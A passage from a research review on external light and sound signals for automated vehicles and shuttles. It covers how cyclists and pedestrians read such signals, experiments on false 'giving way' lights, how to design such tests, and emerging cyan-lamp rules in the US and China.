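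The rise from 30% to 93% overstates the change a little, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of passes. Of the 34 riders with usable recordings, 28 (82%) made no mistakes. Some riders may also have noticed the empty seat earlier and not thought it worth mentioning. Still, most cyclists evidently can see whether a slow car has a driver, and many don't bother to check when its movement doesn't worry them.

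The riders looked back and forth between the car and the path ahead. In the ten seconds before passing, they looked at the car 27% of the time when they had no instructions and 45% when they were searching for a driver. From more than 15 metres away, uninstructed riders tended to look at the ground in front of the car, perhaps to judge where it was heading. Closer in, they looked at the car. At a distance of 5 to 10 metres, they did so a quarter of the time. At that rate, a rider travelling at 18 km/h, who covers the last 15 metres in three seconds, would look at the car for less than one second.

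Berge and colleagues conclude that cyclists must be able to read an eHMI in a single glance. That rules out scrolling text and sequences of symbols. A slowly pulsing light can also fail, because a rider may look while it is dim. A safer design would vary the brightness without letting the light go out.

In the interviews, most riders said they wanted to tell an AV from an ordinary car. They preferred lights, signs or displays on the vehicle, and some wanted sound for complicated or fast situations. A minority wanted nothing extra or worried about having too much to take in. One rider wanted to know when a car was automated so that a distracted person in the driver's seat would not alarm them. That reason does not apply to a shuttle with no driver's seat.

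These answers are weak grounds for adding a signal. The interviewers asked riders directly whether they would like additional communication, and saying yes had no downside for them. The researchers also used ChatGPT to summarise the answers, so the paper reports what "most" riders wanted without giving numbers.

The disguised car in the German study by Harkin and colleagues seems to have affected behaviour even though few people recognised it as automated. Lee and Domeyer report that when the turning car appeared to be automated, pedestrians and cyclists set off sooner in front of it and turned their heads towards it more often, both during and after crossing. These pedestrians and cyclists did not report feeling less safe. Curiosity probably explains some of the extra head-turning, because looking back after crossing cannot help someone cross. However, cyclists who turn to look at the car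 take their eyes off the path.

### What a vehicle can learn from a rider

Cyclists also communicate with vehicles. Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) studied recorded traffic at a Swedish junction without traffic lights, using a game-theoretic model, in which each person's best choice depends on what the other is likely to do. As Lee and Domeyer report, drivers relied on how the cyclist was moving, but the cyclist's pedalling and glances towards the vehicle also affected whether drivers yielded. Professional drivers were less likely to yield than others.

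An AV could use the same cues. A rider who stops pedalling may be about to slow down, and one who has not looked towards the vehicle may not know it is there. Pedalling may be less informative on an electric bicycle, where the motor does part of the work, and almost a third of the riders observed in Glasgow had one. Cyclists in Glasgow turned their heads towards drivers 130 times but gestured only 77 times, so an AV that waited for an arm signal would miss many riders who were about to move across.

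Traffic rules don't reliably predict what cyclists will do either. Lee and Domeyer also summarise a German study of junctions where traffic from the right has priority, which found that cyclists were more likely than drivers to disregard the rule. A vehicle in a shared space should therefore use a rider's movement to predict what the rider will do, and be ready to brake if the prediction is wrong.

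### One signal for everyone, or another for cyclists

Colley and colleagues argue for a single signal because their pulsing cyan light band improved ratings for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Each of their 40 participants, aged 21 to 30, experienced all 18 combinations of three roles and three kinds of surrounding traffic, with and without the band. Perceived safety rose from 0.64 without the band to 1.62 with it, on a scale from −3 to 3, and trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5. The next table gives the results by role, with the ratings averaged over trials with and without the band.

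| Measure | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 1.23 | 0.87 | 1.28 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.21 | 3.29 |
| Usefulness (−2 to 2) | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Effect of the band on when they entered the road or junction | Not significant | 1.4 s later | 1.3 s earlier |

Participants felt least safe as cyclists, but this does not mean the band worked less well in that role. They had to ride straight on while an AV turned right across the cycle path, which is dangerous with or without a light. The simulator's bicycle brakes also responded slowly.

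With the band, cyclists entered the junction later and drivers entered sooner, probably because the band began to blink only once the AV had fully stopped. Participants complained that it came late, and cyclists who might otherwise have rolled on seem to have waited for the light. Colley and colleagues recommend that future signals start three to five seconds before the vehicle arrives. At 10 km/h, the vehicle would then be 8 to 14 metres away, which gives a rider room to respond without stopping.

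The experiment also cannot show that people understand the band without an explanation. According to the paper, nobody explained the signal, but before each trial with the band, participants read that the strip would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross. Every AV they had to deal with yielded, so they never had to use the band to tell a yielding vehicle from one that would keep going.

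Using one signal for both pedestrians and cyclists has practical advantages. The same person may walk and cycle on the same day, and a vehicle in a square often faces pedestrians and cyclists together. A signal meant only for cyclists would also be visible to pedestrians and would use one of the three messages that ISO's guidance allows.

But a light with the same meaning for everyone can still mislead cyclists because of where they are. If a shuttle stops for a pedestrian and its "giving way" light comes on at the front, sides and rear, a cyclist coming up behind who cannot see the pedestrian might take the light as an invitation to pass and ride into the pedestrian's path. A designer could leave the light off the rear, where brake lights already show that the vehicle is slowing. The rear light could stay if tests found that cyclists took it as a warning that someone was crossing.

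The better solution is therefore a shared "giving way" light on the front and sides, plus the side light bar from Li and colleagues' concept for riders alongside. The vehicle should also hold a steady course and avoid sudden stops to help riders pass. Berge and colleagues cite studies in which automated shuttles braked because cyclists overtook them, which an extra light would not prevent.

### How much of the evidence comes from shared spaces

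Most of this evidence comes from junctions and ordinary roads. The Glasgow team observed and tracked cyclists on urban roads and reproduced similar roads in virtual reality. The German and Swedish studies used junctions, as did Colley and colleagues. The Delft path was quiet and slow, but the researchers used a single car and closed the area to other traffic. Five of the 15 studies that Lee and Domeyer introduce include cyclists. Only one of those five, the questionnaire in which British and Australian cyclists rated images, is set in a shared space.

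*The effect of eHMI design on cyclists' crossing behaviour* (van der Poel, 2025), a Delft master's thesis, does test moving cyclists in a shared space. Participants rode a virtual-reality bicycle simulator and met AVs with text, a symbol, lights or no eHMI. Unlike in the cyan-band experiment, some AVs yielded and others did not. Van der Poel found that eHMIs influenced how cyclists crossed, but not consistently across measures such as when they set off and how long they looked.

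Some findings should carry over to shared spaces better than others. A cyclist needs much the same distance to stop from a given speed on any dry, level surface, and a windscreen display cannot be seen from behind, whether in a square or on a road. The frequency of gestures and turn signals is less likely to transfer, because it varied greatly even among five sites in one city. Shared spaces have no traffic lights, so interactions there are probably more frequent than the 25% observed at the Glasgow junction with lights. How often riders would need a signal to resolve those interactions is unknown, but researchers could find out by repeating the Glasgow observations in a busy square.

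## Testing whether the signals help or mislead

A "giving way" light is useful if people understand it and set off sooner or feel safer, but dangerous if it leads them to step in front of a vehicle that isn't going to stop. An experiment in which every vehicle yields can show only the benefit. The cyan light band got its high ratings in such an experiment, so the results don't show what people would have done if it had lit up by mistake.

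### Conditions to compare

To look for both effects, a test team needs vehicles that yield and vehicles that don't, with the light on and off.

| Vehicle | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| Yields | Baseline or missing signal | Correct signal |
| Does not yield | Correctly dark | False signal |

The team should run the light-off conditions with both a vehicle that has no eHMI and an equipped vehicle whose light stays dark. People who have learned to expect the light may take a dark one as a refusal and wait for a vehicle that has already stopped. The vehicle without an eHMI should also brake as early and smoothly as the equipped one. Otherwise, the light may only be making up for poor driving.

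Over-reliance can then be given a number:

over-reliance = share of people who step out when the light is on − share who step out when it is off, in front of a vehicle that does not yield.

Five measures cover most of what a designer needs to know.

| Measure | What to record | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing start | Time since the vehicle passed a fixed point, with its speed and distance | Starting the clock when braking begins, if that point varies |
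| Unsafe crossings | People in the vehicle's path who would be hit if it kept going | Treating repeated trials as different people |
| Comprehension without teaching | What people think the vehicle will do at their first encounter | Explaining the light beforehand |
| Gaze | Whether people check the vehicle and other traffic before stepping out | Assuming that less looking is better |
| Trust | Ratings before and after a failure | Assuming that more trust is better |

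Tests have to measure comprehension first, because people quickly learn what a light signal means. *One Solution Fits all?*, by Lau, Jipp and Oehl, cites a virtual-reality study in which 85% of participants fully understood a light signal after two encounters. Therefore, only the first encounter shows how a newcomer will react.

### A false signal in a virtual shared space

In *Matching vs. Mismatching Signals of External Human-Machine Interface and Vehicle Kinematics*, Lau, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024) tested a false signal in a virtual shared space. A small car or a bus approached and either yielded or kept going. The vehicle had no external human-machine interface (eHMI), a static one (a steady light strip that meant it was driving itself) or a dynamic one (a strip that also pulsed to show that it was yielding). The German Aerospace Center (DLR), which ran the study, reports in *Safe interaction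 between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2025) that participants used a hand controller to indicate when they would cross.

When the vehicle yielded, people began crossing earliest with the dynamic eHMI. They also trusted the vehicle most and felt safest with that eHMI. But Lee and Domeyer report that 3 of 31 participants crossed unsafely when the dynamic eHMI signalled yielding and the vehicle kept going. No participants did so with the static eHMI or without an eHMI.

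Three out of 31 is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 26%. A count of zero is uncertain too, since 0 out of 31 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. If the same people experienced both conditions, McNemar's test uses only those who behaved differently in the two. Three people crossed only with the false signal and nobody crossed only without it, so the exact result is

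*p* = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25.

If they were separate groups of 31, Fisher's exact test would give almost the same p-value, 0.24. The study therefore doesn't establish that the false signal caused the unsafe crossings, but it can't rule out that such a signal would mislead a quarter of pedestrians. If nobody stepped out without the signal, six people would have to do so with it for the difference to be significant (*p* = 0.03). If the true rate were 10%, a study would need about 80 participants to have an 80% chance of at least six people stepping out.

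Lau and colleagues conclude that people tended to rely on the vehicle's movement when the signals conflicted. That fairly describes the other 28 participants, but an error by one person in ten would be serious for a vehicle that meets hundreds of people a day.

Lau's dissertation, *Interaction between Pedestrians and Highly Automated Vehicles* (2025), which includes this experiment and three others, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that pedestrians relied on the dynamic eHMI even when it conflicted with the vehicle's movement. One reason is an earlier online study in which people rated videos. According to the dissertation, they felt safe when the eHMI falsely signalled yielding. It would be more accurate to say they felt safer, since for the small car the false signal raised perceived safety from 2.37 to 3.58 on a seven-point scale, which is still below the midpoint. The videos also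 stopped with the vehicle 11 metres away, so viewers never saw it drive on. In virtual reality, people rated the mismatch particularly badly, possibly because they did see what happened next.

### Reliance after many correct signals

People may follow a false signal more readily after many correct ones. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested this with 60 people who walked across a projected street in a Leeds simulator. An automated car came round a bend at 48 km/h. A pulsing white band usually lit up when the car was going to yield, and never when it was not. After 36 such trials, the band lit up but the car kept going.

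Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car reached them. In the 12 earlier trials in which the car did not yield and the band stayed dark, they were on the road in only four of 636 passes, so the band evidently led many of them to step onto the road.

This rate is much higher than in the virtual shared space. The participants had read that the light meant the car was yielding, and it had been right 18 times in the main trials. They also had little time to correct a mistake. The band lit up when the car was 38 metres, or 2.8 seconds, away, and walking across the 4.2-metre lane takes about three seconds. A shuttle travelling at 10 km/h would need almost 14 seconds to cover 38 metres, and it could stop within two metres if someone stepped out. Low speed should therefore make a false signal less harmful, but it may not make people less likely to follow it.

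Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded seven other participants who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding, because pedestrians don't do this in real traffic. Excluding them was reasonable, but their behavior shows that some people in virtual reality don't act as if they could be hurt.

After the failure, trust dropped to about 2 out of 10, but it recovered almost entirely in the next trials. After 12 more trials, the light failed again. This time, five of the 53 people were on the road, all from the group that normally saw the light one second after braking began. None of the 28 people who normally saw it one second before braking made the mistake again. The researchers had expected the early light to be more dangerous. They suggest that it gave people time to learn to wait and check that the car was slowing. The difference between the groups was significant (*p* =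 0.019), but because it was unexpected, another team should repeat the test before designers rely on the result.

Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) studied repeated failures at a lower speed in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*. They showed 36 people videos of a car approaching at 15 km/h in a university car park, which the researchers treated as a shared space. Participants imagined crossing an empty parking space. A sweeping light in the windscreen meant the car would let them cross.

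| Rating (1–7) | After explanation only | After 18 correct trials | After 18 more trials, 6 of them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the eHMI | 4.75 | 5.32 | 4.04 |
| Feeling of safety | – | 5.69 | 4.22 |

People aged 65 and over trusted the eHMI more than those aged 18 to 40 (5.17 against 4.29), and the older group's ratings of its usefulness fell less after the malfunctions. This is a concern because older pedestrians suffer more severe injuries when they are hit. However, the drop in trust did not differ significantly between the age groups, and the study had only 17 older participants.

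The ratings also don't measure how many people a malfunction would endanger. In half of the malfunctions, the car displayed the crossing light but drove straight on without entering the pedestrian's path, so following the light would have been harmless. In the other half, it turned into the parking space without displaying the crossing light. Participants seem to have rated the system lower for being inconsistent, whether or not the mistake was dangerous. Designers should also hope that trust falls after such mistakes, because people ought to trust an unreliable light less.

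### Crossing in front of a real vehicle

DLR researchers also tested a real vehicle on a closed track. In *From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 43 people crossed in front of a van with a hidden driver and a cyan light strip. The van approached at 30 km/h and braked either gently from 27.5 metres away or harder from 20 metres. The dynamic eHMI began to pulse at 27.5 metres in both cases. With the dynamic eHMI, people set off an average of 1.52 seconds after braking began, compared with 2.50 seconds with no eHMI and 2.66 seconds with the static one.

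They also appeared to set off about a second sooner when the van braked late. Most of that difference arises because timing started at 27.5 metres for early braking but at 20 metres for late braking, and the van took 0.9 seconds to travel between the two points. The next table shows the published averages recalculated from the same point in every condition, along with the van's approximate speed when people set off.

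| Condition | Start after braking began | Start after the van passed 27.5 m | Van's speed at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eHMI, early braking | 3.06 s | 3.06 s | 11 km/h |
| No eHMI, late braking | 1.94 s | 2.84 s | 11 km/h |
| Dynamic eHMI, early braking | 1.96 s | 1.96 s | 18 km/h |
| Dynamic eHMI, late braking | 1.08 s | 1.98 s | 19 km/h |

Without an eHMI, people waited until the van had slowed to about 11 km/h, regardless of how it braked. With the dynamic eHMI, they set off about two seconds after it began to pulse, while the van was still travelling at 18 or 19 km/h. When the van braked late, seven of the 43 set off before it had begun to brake. The light had largely replaced braking as the cue they acted on. It saved them about a second, but they checked the van's movement less before setting off.

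The instructions encouraged this, because the researchers explained the light beforehand and asked participants to cross as soon as they recognised that the van intended to yield. Participants also wore ear muffs, so they could not hear the motor slowing the van. People who come across the light by chance would probably respond more slowly.

The static eHMI scored lower than no eHMI on two measures. People rated the safety of the van's behaviour at 4.42 out of 7 with the static light, 4.88 with none and 5.73 with the dynamic light. They rated the pleasantness of the encounter at 5.09 out of 9 with the static light, 6.53 with none and 7.41 with the dynamic light. Lau and colleagues suggest that people were waiting for the static light to pulse. A lamp that shows only the driving mode can therefore make people less comfortable than no lamp, at least once they have learned that the same lamp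 sometimes gives other information.

Results from other real-vehicle tests are more consistent on how people feel than on when they cross. Lau and colleagues report that Loew and colleagues (2022), who also used a hidden driver, found that people set off significantly earlier with a slowly pulsing light band than with no eHMI. In a similar test by Faas and colleagues (2020), people felt safer and trusted the vehicle more with an eHMI, but they did not set off at significantly different times. Loew's pedestrians had the right of way because the car came from their left. The light may have reassured them that the car would yield as required, but in a shared space the light would also have to settle who goes first.

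### Signals that take attention without helping

Signals can also do harm by drawing attention away from the rest of the traffic. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, tracked the eyes of 61 people aged 18 to 27 as they watched videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h. The researchers compared five versions of the car, each of the last three adding a feature to the one before:

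- a car with a visible driver
- a car with nobody in the driver's seat
- the same car with text identifying it as automated
- the same car with a sensor on the roof as well
- the same car with an icon in the grille that showed whether it was yielding.

The car's movement influenced people's decisions most. The text and the roof sensor attracted more and longer looks, especially when the car was yielding, but did not change how quickly people decided. With the icon, people looked less, found the car's behaviour clearer and decided to cross sooner.

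The cues that did not help carried no information about what the car would do next. The finding is a good reason to keep labels off the bodywork, but it is not evidence against a "giving way" light. It is weaker support for adding an icon, because the icon appeared only on cars that already had the text and the sensor. The icon may have made up for distractions that a car without them would not have.

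The icon also always matched the car's movement, so people may have looked less because they understood the car faster or because they had stopped checking it. A few false signals would help to separate these explanations. If the people who looked least were also the most likely to step out in response to a false signal, the icon would be reducing how much people look but making them less safe.

### Signals seen by several people

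A light can mislead people even when it works correctly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that if a vehicle signalled that it was stopping for someone further along, it would look to other pedestrians like the same failure. In a busy square, this would probably happen far more often than an electronic fault.

Suppose a shuttle travelling at 10 km/h is going to stop 2.5 metres short of a woman who is crossing, and a man is waiting to cross five metres nearer to the shuttle. If the shuttle brakes at 1 m/s², its "giving way" light comes on 1.4 metres before it reaches the man's path, and it passes him at 8 km/h. If it brakes at 0.4 m/s², the light comes on 7.1 metres before his path, and it passes him at 5 km/h. Gentler braking gives a single pedestrian more warning, but here it also gives the man more time to conclude wrongly that the shuttle is stopping for him.

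The shuttle could avoid this by stopping for the man first, or by keeping its light off until it has passed him. A vehicle following this rule would light up only when it will stop short of everyone waiting near its path. In a dense crowd, the light might rarely come on before the vehicle has almost stopped, and by then it adds little to what people can already tell from the vehicle's movement.

Lee's virtual-reality experiment is a useful model for testing signals when a vehicle's slowing is ambiguous. The automated vehicle slowed either for the pedestrian or for traffic ahead, so the pedestrian could not tell from the slowing alone whether it was yielding to them. The experiment compared a pulsing light band with flashing headlights. A shared-space version could replace the traffic ahead with another pedestrian at varying distances.

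Other people also influence when someone crosses. Lee and Domeyer describe a virtual-reality study by Hübner and colleagues in which participants crossed earlier and more confidently in a group. One person who follows a false light might therefore lead others to cross too. To separate the light's effect from the crowd's, the team needs a real or virtual companion who starts to cross in some trials and waits in others. Alam, Dey and colleagues placed a second pedestrian at the kerb beside each of their 50 participants. Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022) also studied the behaviour of other pedestrians, but with only 18 participants, too few to measure how often someone follows a companion into danger.

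Several vehicles create a similar problem, since a pedestrian may see one light on and another off. A test should include an equipped vehicle that yields and a second one behind it that doesn't. It should mainly measure whether people look for the second vehicle before they reach its path.

### Choosing a method for each question

No single method can cover all these conditions.

| Method | Most useful for | Main weakness |
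|---|---|---|
| Pictures and videos | First-time comprehension, gaze, false signals without danger | People judge a risk they don't face |
| Virtual reality | Crossing start, false signals, several people | Some people take risks they would not take on a street |
| Wizard of Oz study | Visibility of real lights, natural walking | Researchers cannot safely stage dangerous false signals |
| Automated vehicles in service | Habits over months, how often signals are wrong | Researchers cannot control the encounters |

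Rouchitsas and Alm consider screen-based studies stronger evidence that eHMIs are useful than studies with physical prototypes, partly because most of the screen-based studies measured reaction time or accuracy. They acknowledge that the safety of a laboratory or home may explain some of the benefit. Screen-based studies are therefore good for rejecting signals that people don't understand, but not for showing that the remaining signals are safe.

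False signals are best tested mainly in virtual reality. On the test track, Lau and colleagues warned participants that the van would sometimes not stop, and they kept the eHMI off in those trials. Nobody crossed in front of the van, but keeping the eHMI off meant that the researchers could not test a light that wrongly indicated the van would stop. A Wizard of Oz study can still include a missing signal, or a light that comes on slightly before the vehicle brakes.

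Testing the effects of repeated exposure takes longer. Joisten and colleagues designed a shared-space field experiment with three sessions per participant, and continuously measured how safe people felt about crossing. Hensch and colleagues cite another study in which trust in an eHMI rose steadily over three sessions in three weeks. A team that wants to know whether this trust becomes over-reliance should show half of the participants the first false signal in the first session and the other half in the last. If everyone sees it last, the team cannot separate the effect of habit from the effect of the signal itself.

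The team should also decide in advance how many unsafe crossings it would accept. It would need about 370 participants, none of whom crossed unsafely, to show with 95% confidence that a false signal misleads fewer than one person in a hundred. Few laboratories can test that many people, so designers will also have to make false signals rare and ensure that the vehicle can stop when somebody follows one.

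### Whether automated vehicles need eHMIs

Researchers disagree about whether automated vehicles need new eHMIs, a dispute that Eisele (2025) identifies as key in *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*. Sceptics argue that a well-driven vehicle already gives people what they need. The review *eHMI* describes a test in which pedestrians met a car with a fake sensor and no eHMI, and all of them crossed without hesitation. But the researchers had only video recordings to judge from, and the test took place just after a roundabout, where cars are probably slow and drivers expect to stop. The test shows only that people can manage without an eHMI in that kind of place.

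Lee and Domeyer criticise eHMI research more generally, arguing that researchers have relied on contrived encounters, overlooked side effects and too often compared an eHMI only with no eHMI. They consider the need for eHMIs uncertain without clear measures of success. One of their examples is Gwak and colleagues' driving-simulator study of automated trucks. When a truck's eHMI came on at the start of a merge, nearby drivers made more abrupt lane changes. When it came on 300 metres earlier, drivers found the truck easier to avoid. Whether the same message helped or did harm depended on its timing, so a general verdict on eHMIs would mean little.

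In a paper subtitled "Gimmick or necessity?", de Winter and Dodou (2022) argue, according to Lyu and colleagues, that eHMIs are important because they could make encounters more efficient, make a vehicle's intentions visible and help pedestrians accept AVs. The test-track results support the first claim, since people set off about a second sooner with the dynamic eHMI. But that gain is only a convenience, and the same light led some people to set off before the van braked. Greater acceptance is also a mixed benefit if the vehicle's light is sometimes wrong.

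A better answer to the sceptics is that movement cannot help when a stationary vehicle is about to set off or when people are facing away. Experiments showing that pedestrians can interpret a braking car do not apply to these cases. The car in Sydney waited two and a half minutes behind people who did not know it was there, so having the vehicle wait, as sceptics might suggest, can cause long delays.

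This argument favours messages that few researchers have studied. Yue and colleagues report that 97% of existing designs focus on the vehicle's intention to yield, which is also the intention a vehicle can best show by braking. A false "I am giving way" is also more dangerous than a false "I am about to set off", because it can bring someone into the vehicle's path rather than make them wait a few seconds. A setting-off signal still carries some risk, because people who have learned to expect it may stay in front of a vehicle that moves without it. A test of that signal should therefore include trials in which it is missing.

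## Checking the design against lighting rules and vehicles in service

A "giving way" light can be illegal to fit even if it does well in every test with pedestrians. Lighting rules assign fixed meanings to colours, positions and flashing patterns, and an extra lamp can make those meanings less clear.

### Why a new lamp needs permission

Drivers everywhere know the basic meanings of vehicle lights. Red marks the rear of a car or shows that it is braking, amber shows that it is turning, and white faces forwards or shows that it is reversing. Turn signals and hazard lights flash, while most other lamps stay steady. Flashing blue or red lights are reserved for emergency vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026), American passenger cars have used only red, amber and white for decades.

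In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108 lists the lamps a vehicle must have and forbids any added lamp that makes the required lamps less effective. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles but cannot certify one with a lamp that conflicts with the standard. For such a lamp, they have to ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to change the standard or grant an exemption.

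Changing the standard is slow. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2005) describes amendments for new kinds of headlamp and later for the high central brake light. To sell headlamps that adapt their beam to other traffic, Toyota had to petition for an amendment. The agency granted the petition and proposed a rule in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2018), but it did not issue the final rule until 2022. A "giving way" light would also need a new meaning, whereas those headlamps improved a lamp that every car already had.

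An exemption can be quicker. When a lorry stops on an American road, its driver normally has to set out three reflective triangles or at least six flares. A driverless lorry has no one to do this. *Self-Driving Trucks Get Flashing Light Pass from Feds?* (2026) describes a request by Aurora, which operates such lorries, to use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. The notice appeared in April 2026. The agency that regulates commercial lorries granted a five-year exemption from 7 October, according to *Trucks Get Green Light for Flashing Amber Brake Lights*. But amber beacons already warn of a hazard, so Aurora did not have to teach anyone a new signal.

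### The American proposal for cyan lamps

On 23 October 2026, NHTSA proposed a new category of lamp to show that an automated driving system (ADS) is operating the vehicle. *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels* (2026) lists the notice, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 108 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, as Federal Register document 2026-21794.

The lamps would be cyan, a blue-green that other vehicle lamps do not use. Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, gives the main conditions:

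- A vehicle would have one or two lamps at the front, at the rear and on each side, making four to eight in total.
- Each lamp would sit at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground and stay visually separate from other lights.
- A single front or rear lamp would go on the vehicle's centreline, while a pair would need matching heights and even spacing.
- All the lamps would switch on and off together and shine steadily.
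- They would light up only while the automated system is driving and nobody on board has to watch the road.

Manufacturers could legally leave the lamps off driverless cars, but those that fitted them could not add further cyan lights along the body.

NHTSA wants to prevent a patchwork of signals that could confuse or distract other drivers. It based the specifications on J3134, a standard from the engineering society SAE. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that the agency has not quantified any safety benefit and considers the available information insufficient to require the lamps. That is reasonable, given how little a label has helped pedestrians in experiments.

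The proposal would also remove some requirements that assume a human driver. For example, certain rules about turn signal, hazard light and headlamp controls would apply only to vehicles with manually operated driving controls.

The notice appeared in the Federal Register on 26 October, with comments due by 25 November. Claims Journal notes that such proposals often take several months or more to become final, so designers should treat the details as provisional.

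Even if the rule takes effect unchanged, the lamps will give pedestrians information only when lit. If no lamp is lit, a human may be driving, the system may be driving under a human's supervision, or the manufacturer may not have fitted the lamps.

### Mercedes-Benz, China and Europe

The idea came from Mercedes-Benz, according to Dow (2026) in *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for robotaxis, following Mercedes/China*. The company developed turquoise lamps for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that drives the car under certain conditions without requiring the person in the driver's seat to supervise. Potter writes that Mercedes tested the lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. The company has since abandoned that approach for a more advanced Level 2 system, in which the driver remains responsible throughout, according to an article from The Verge that lamplighter (2026) reposted in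 *Feds Want Robotaxis to Signal 'I'm driving' with Cyan-colored Lights*.

Chinese manufacturers put small blue lights on cars with Level 2 systems. The lights broke the national installation standard, GB 4785. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China’s MIIT bars automakers from offering blue ADAS indicator lamps* reports that the standard limits exterior lighting to white, red, yellow and amber. Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026) reports that the authorities barred the lights from newly certified passenger cars starting 27 July 2026.

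On 20 October, three days before the American announcement, China's industry ministry published a draft that would allow blue-green lamps on vehicles at Level 3 or above. Xinhua's *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026) reports that the draft would ban them on all other vehicles. Liu (2026) gives more detail in *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标！L3级及以上自动驾驶拟启用蓝绿色标志灯*, a report in China's National Business Daily. The two drafts are similar enough that one lamp design might satisfy both.

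| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Cyan | Blue-green |
| When lit | System is driving and nobody on board has to watch the road | Level 3 or higher system is active |
| Who controls it | Comes on only in automated driving | Automatic, with no manual switch |
| Must manufacturers fit it? | No | Described as optional equipment |
| Comments close | 25 November 2026 | 19 December 2026 |
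| Start date | Not set | 1 January 2028 proposed |

The Chinese draft would also ban text on lamps other than illuminated logos, and light patterns that form expressive human or animal faces or other human-like figures. The restriction on patterns would rule out cartoon eyes and a smile on the front of a car, and perhaps the waving hand proposed by Li and colleagues. Vehicles on public roads could not light any undefined lamp while the automated system is off. As Liu reports it, this wording may allow a new signal while the system is on, but a manufacturer would need the ministry to confirm that.

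Most of Europe uses the United Nations vehicle regulations instead. Regulation 48 covers which lamps a car has and where they go. It forbids potentially confusing red light at the front, and white light at the rear except from reversing lamps. National law can add to these rules. German law, for example, allows only lighting that the rules prescribe or permit, so a designer there cannot assume that an unmentioned lamp is legal.

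Driving Vision News reports that the UN regulations used in Europe allow only a restricted list of road projections, whereas China has allowed them, including signalling projections, without such a list. PaveFlow's projected path and the projected brake light in the concept by Li and colleagues therefore seem easier to introduce in China. However, China had not yet revised its rules for installing such lamps on vehicles when Driving Vision News reported the change. The Chinese text that allowed projections had also dropped a turquoise lamp for automated driving while experts tried to reach agreement, and the October draft brings it back.

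### What the lamp tells a pedestrian

People who had encountered driverless shuttles rated messages about turning, stopping, setting off, speed and whether the shuttle had detected them. A cyan lamp shows only that a computer is driving, so a pedestrian still has to watch the car to find out whether it will stop.

Other people have better reasons to want the label. Dow gives the example of a police officer who needs to know that the driver's seat is empty, or a rescuer at a crash who might otherwise search for a missing driver. Wang Yu, of a Chinese productivity association, told the National Business Daily that the lamp should come on only when responsibility for driving changes. In his view, a lamp on a Level 2 car is misleading because the driver is still responsible. These are good arguments for a standard lamp, but they have more to do with roadside stops and the aftermath of crashes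 than with who goes first in a square.

The lamp could help pedestrians most when somebody is sitting in the driver's seat, because it signals that they shouldn't rely on that person's gaze. A vehicle with no driver's seat doesn't present this misleading cue, so the lamp adds much less.

One objection is that people will take advantage of a car they know to be automated, because they expect it to stop for anyone. In a busy shared space, this could leave the car unable to move. The evidence is mixed. In the German study by Harkin and colleagues, people set off sooner in front of the apparently automated car. But who or what appeared to be driving made little difference to ratings of the Chemnitz shuttle, or to overtaking in the experiment by Mohammad and colleagues.

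None of these studies used a label, and most of the participants had little experience with AVs. People may start to exploit automated cars only after many encounters in which the car always stops. A label would make those cars easier to identify, but many robotaxis already have conspicuous roof sensors, so leaving off the lamp would not hide them.

Tests have so far produced little evidence that the label makes crossing easier or safer. Neither the text label tested by Lyu and colleagues nor the steady cyan strip on DLR's test track led people to decide or set off sooner. The case for labelling therefore rests on its value to police, rescuers and people who would otherwise trust a passenger's look.

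### What this means for a "giving way" light

Pedestrians would find a signal that the vehicle is yielding more useful than one showing that the system is driving, but the proposed lamps would restrict how manufacturers could show yielding. Colley and colleagues chose a slowly pulsing cyan band for this purpose, and DLR's strip also pulsed in cyan. Under the American proposal, cyan lamps would be steady and mean only that the system is driving. A manufacturer could not make them pulse or add a separate cyan band.

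If steady cyan becomes common, a pulsing cyan light would also be risky for people who haven't learned the difference. Someone might see the steady lamp on a moving car, remember that cyan once meant the car was giving way, and step out. A cyclist who sees a pulsing light for a fraction of a second might not notice that it is pulsing.

Other colours have drawbacks too. Red suggests braking, amber suggests turning and green suggests permission to go. White is probably the least confusing at the front, but a pulsing white band like the one in the Leeds experiment on false signals could resemble flashing headlights, which British drivers should not read as an invitation. White would also be unsuitable at the rear, where it means reversing.

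A designer therefore has two realistic options. One is to petition for permission to use a yielding signal, as Toyota did for its headlamps, with test results that cover false signals. The other is to show yielding through early, smooth braking and add only signals that the lighting rules don't cover. A short sound before setting off and speech for people who are blocking the way need no new lamp, though they must still meet any rules on noise and alert sounds. The side light bar for cyclists is also easier to defend if it is amber and flashes in step with the turn signal, because it then repeats a message already recognised in law.

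### From Google's patent to vehicles in service

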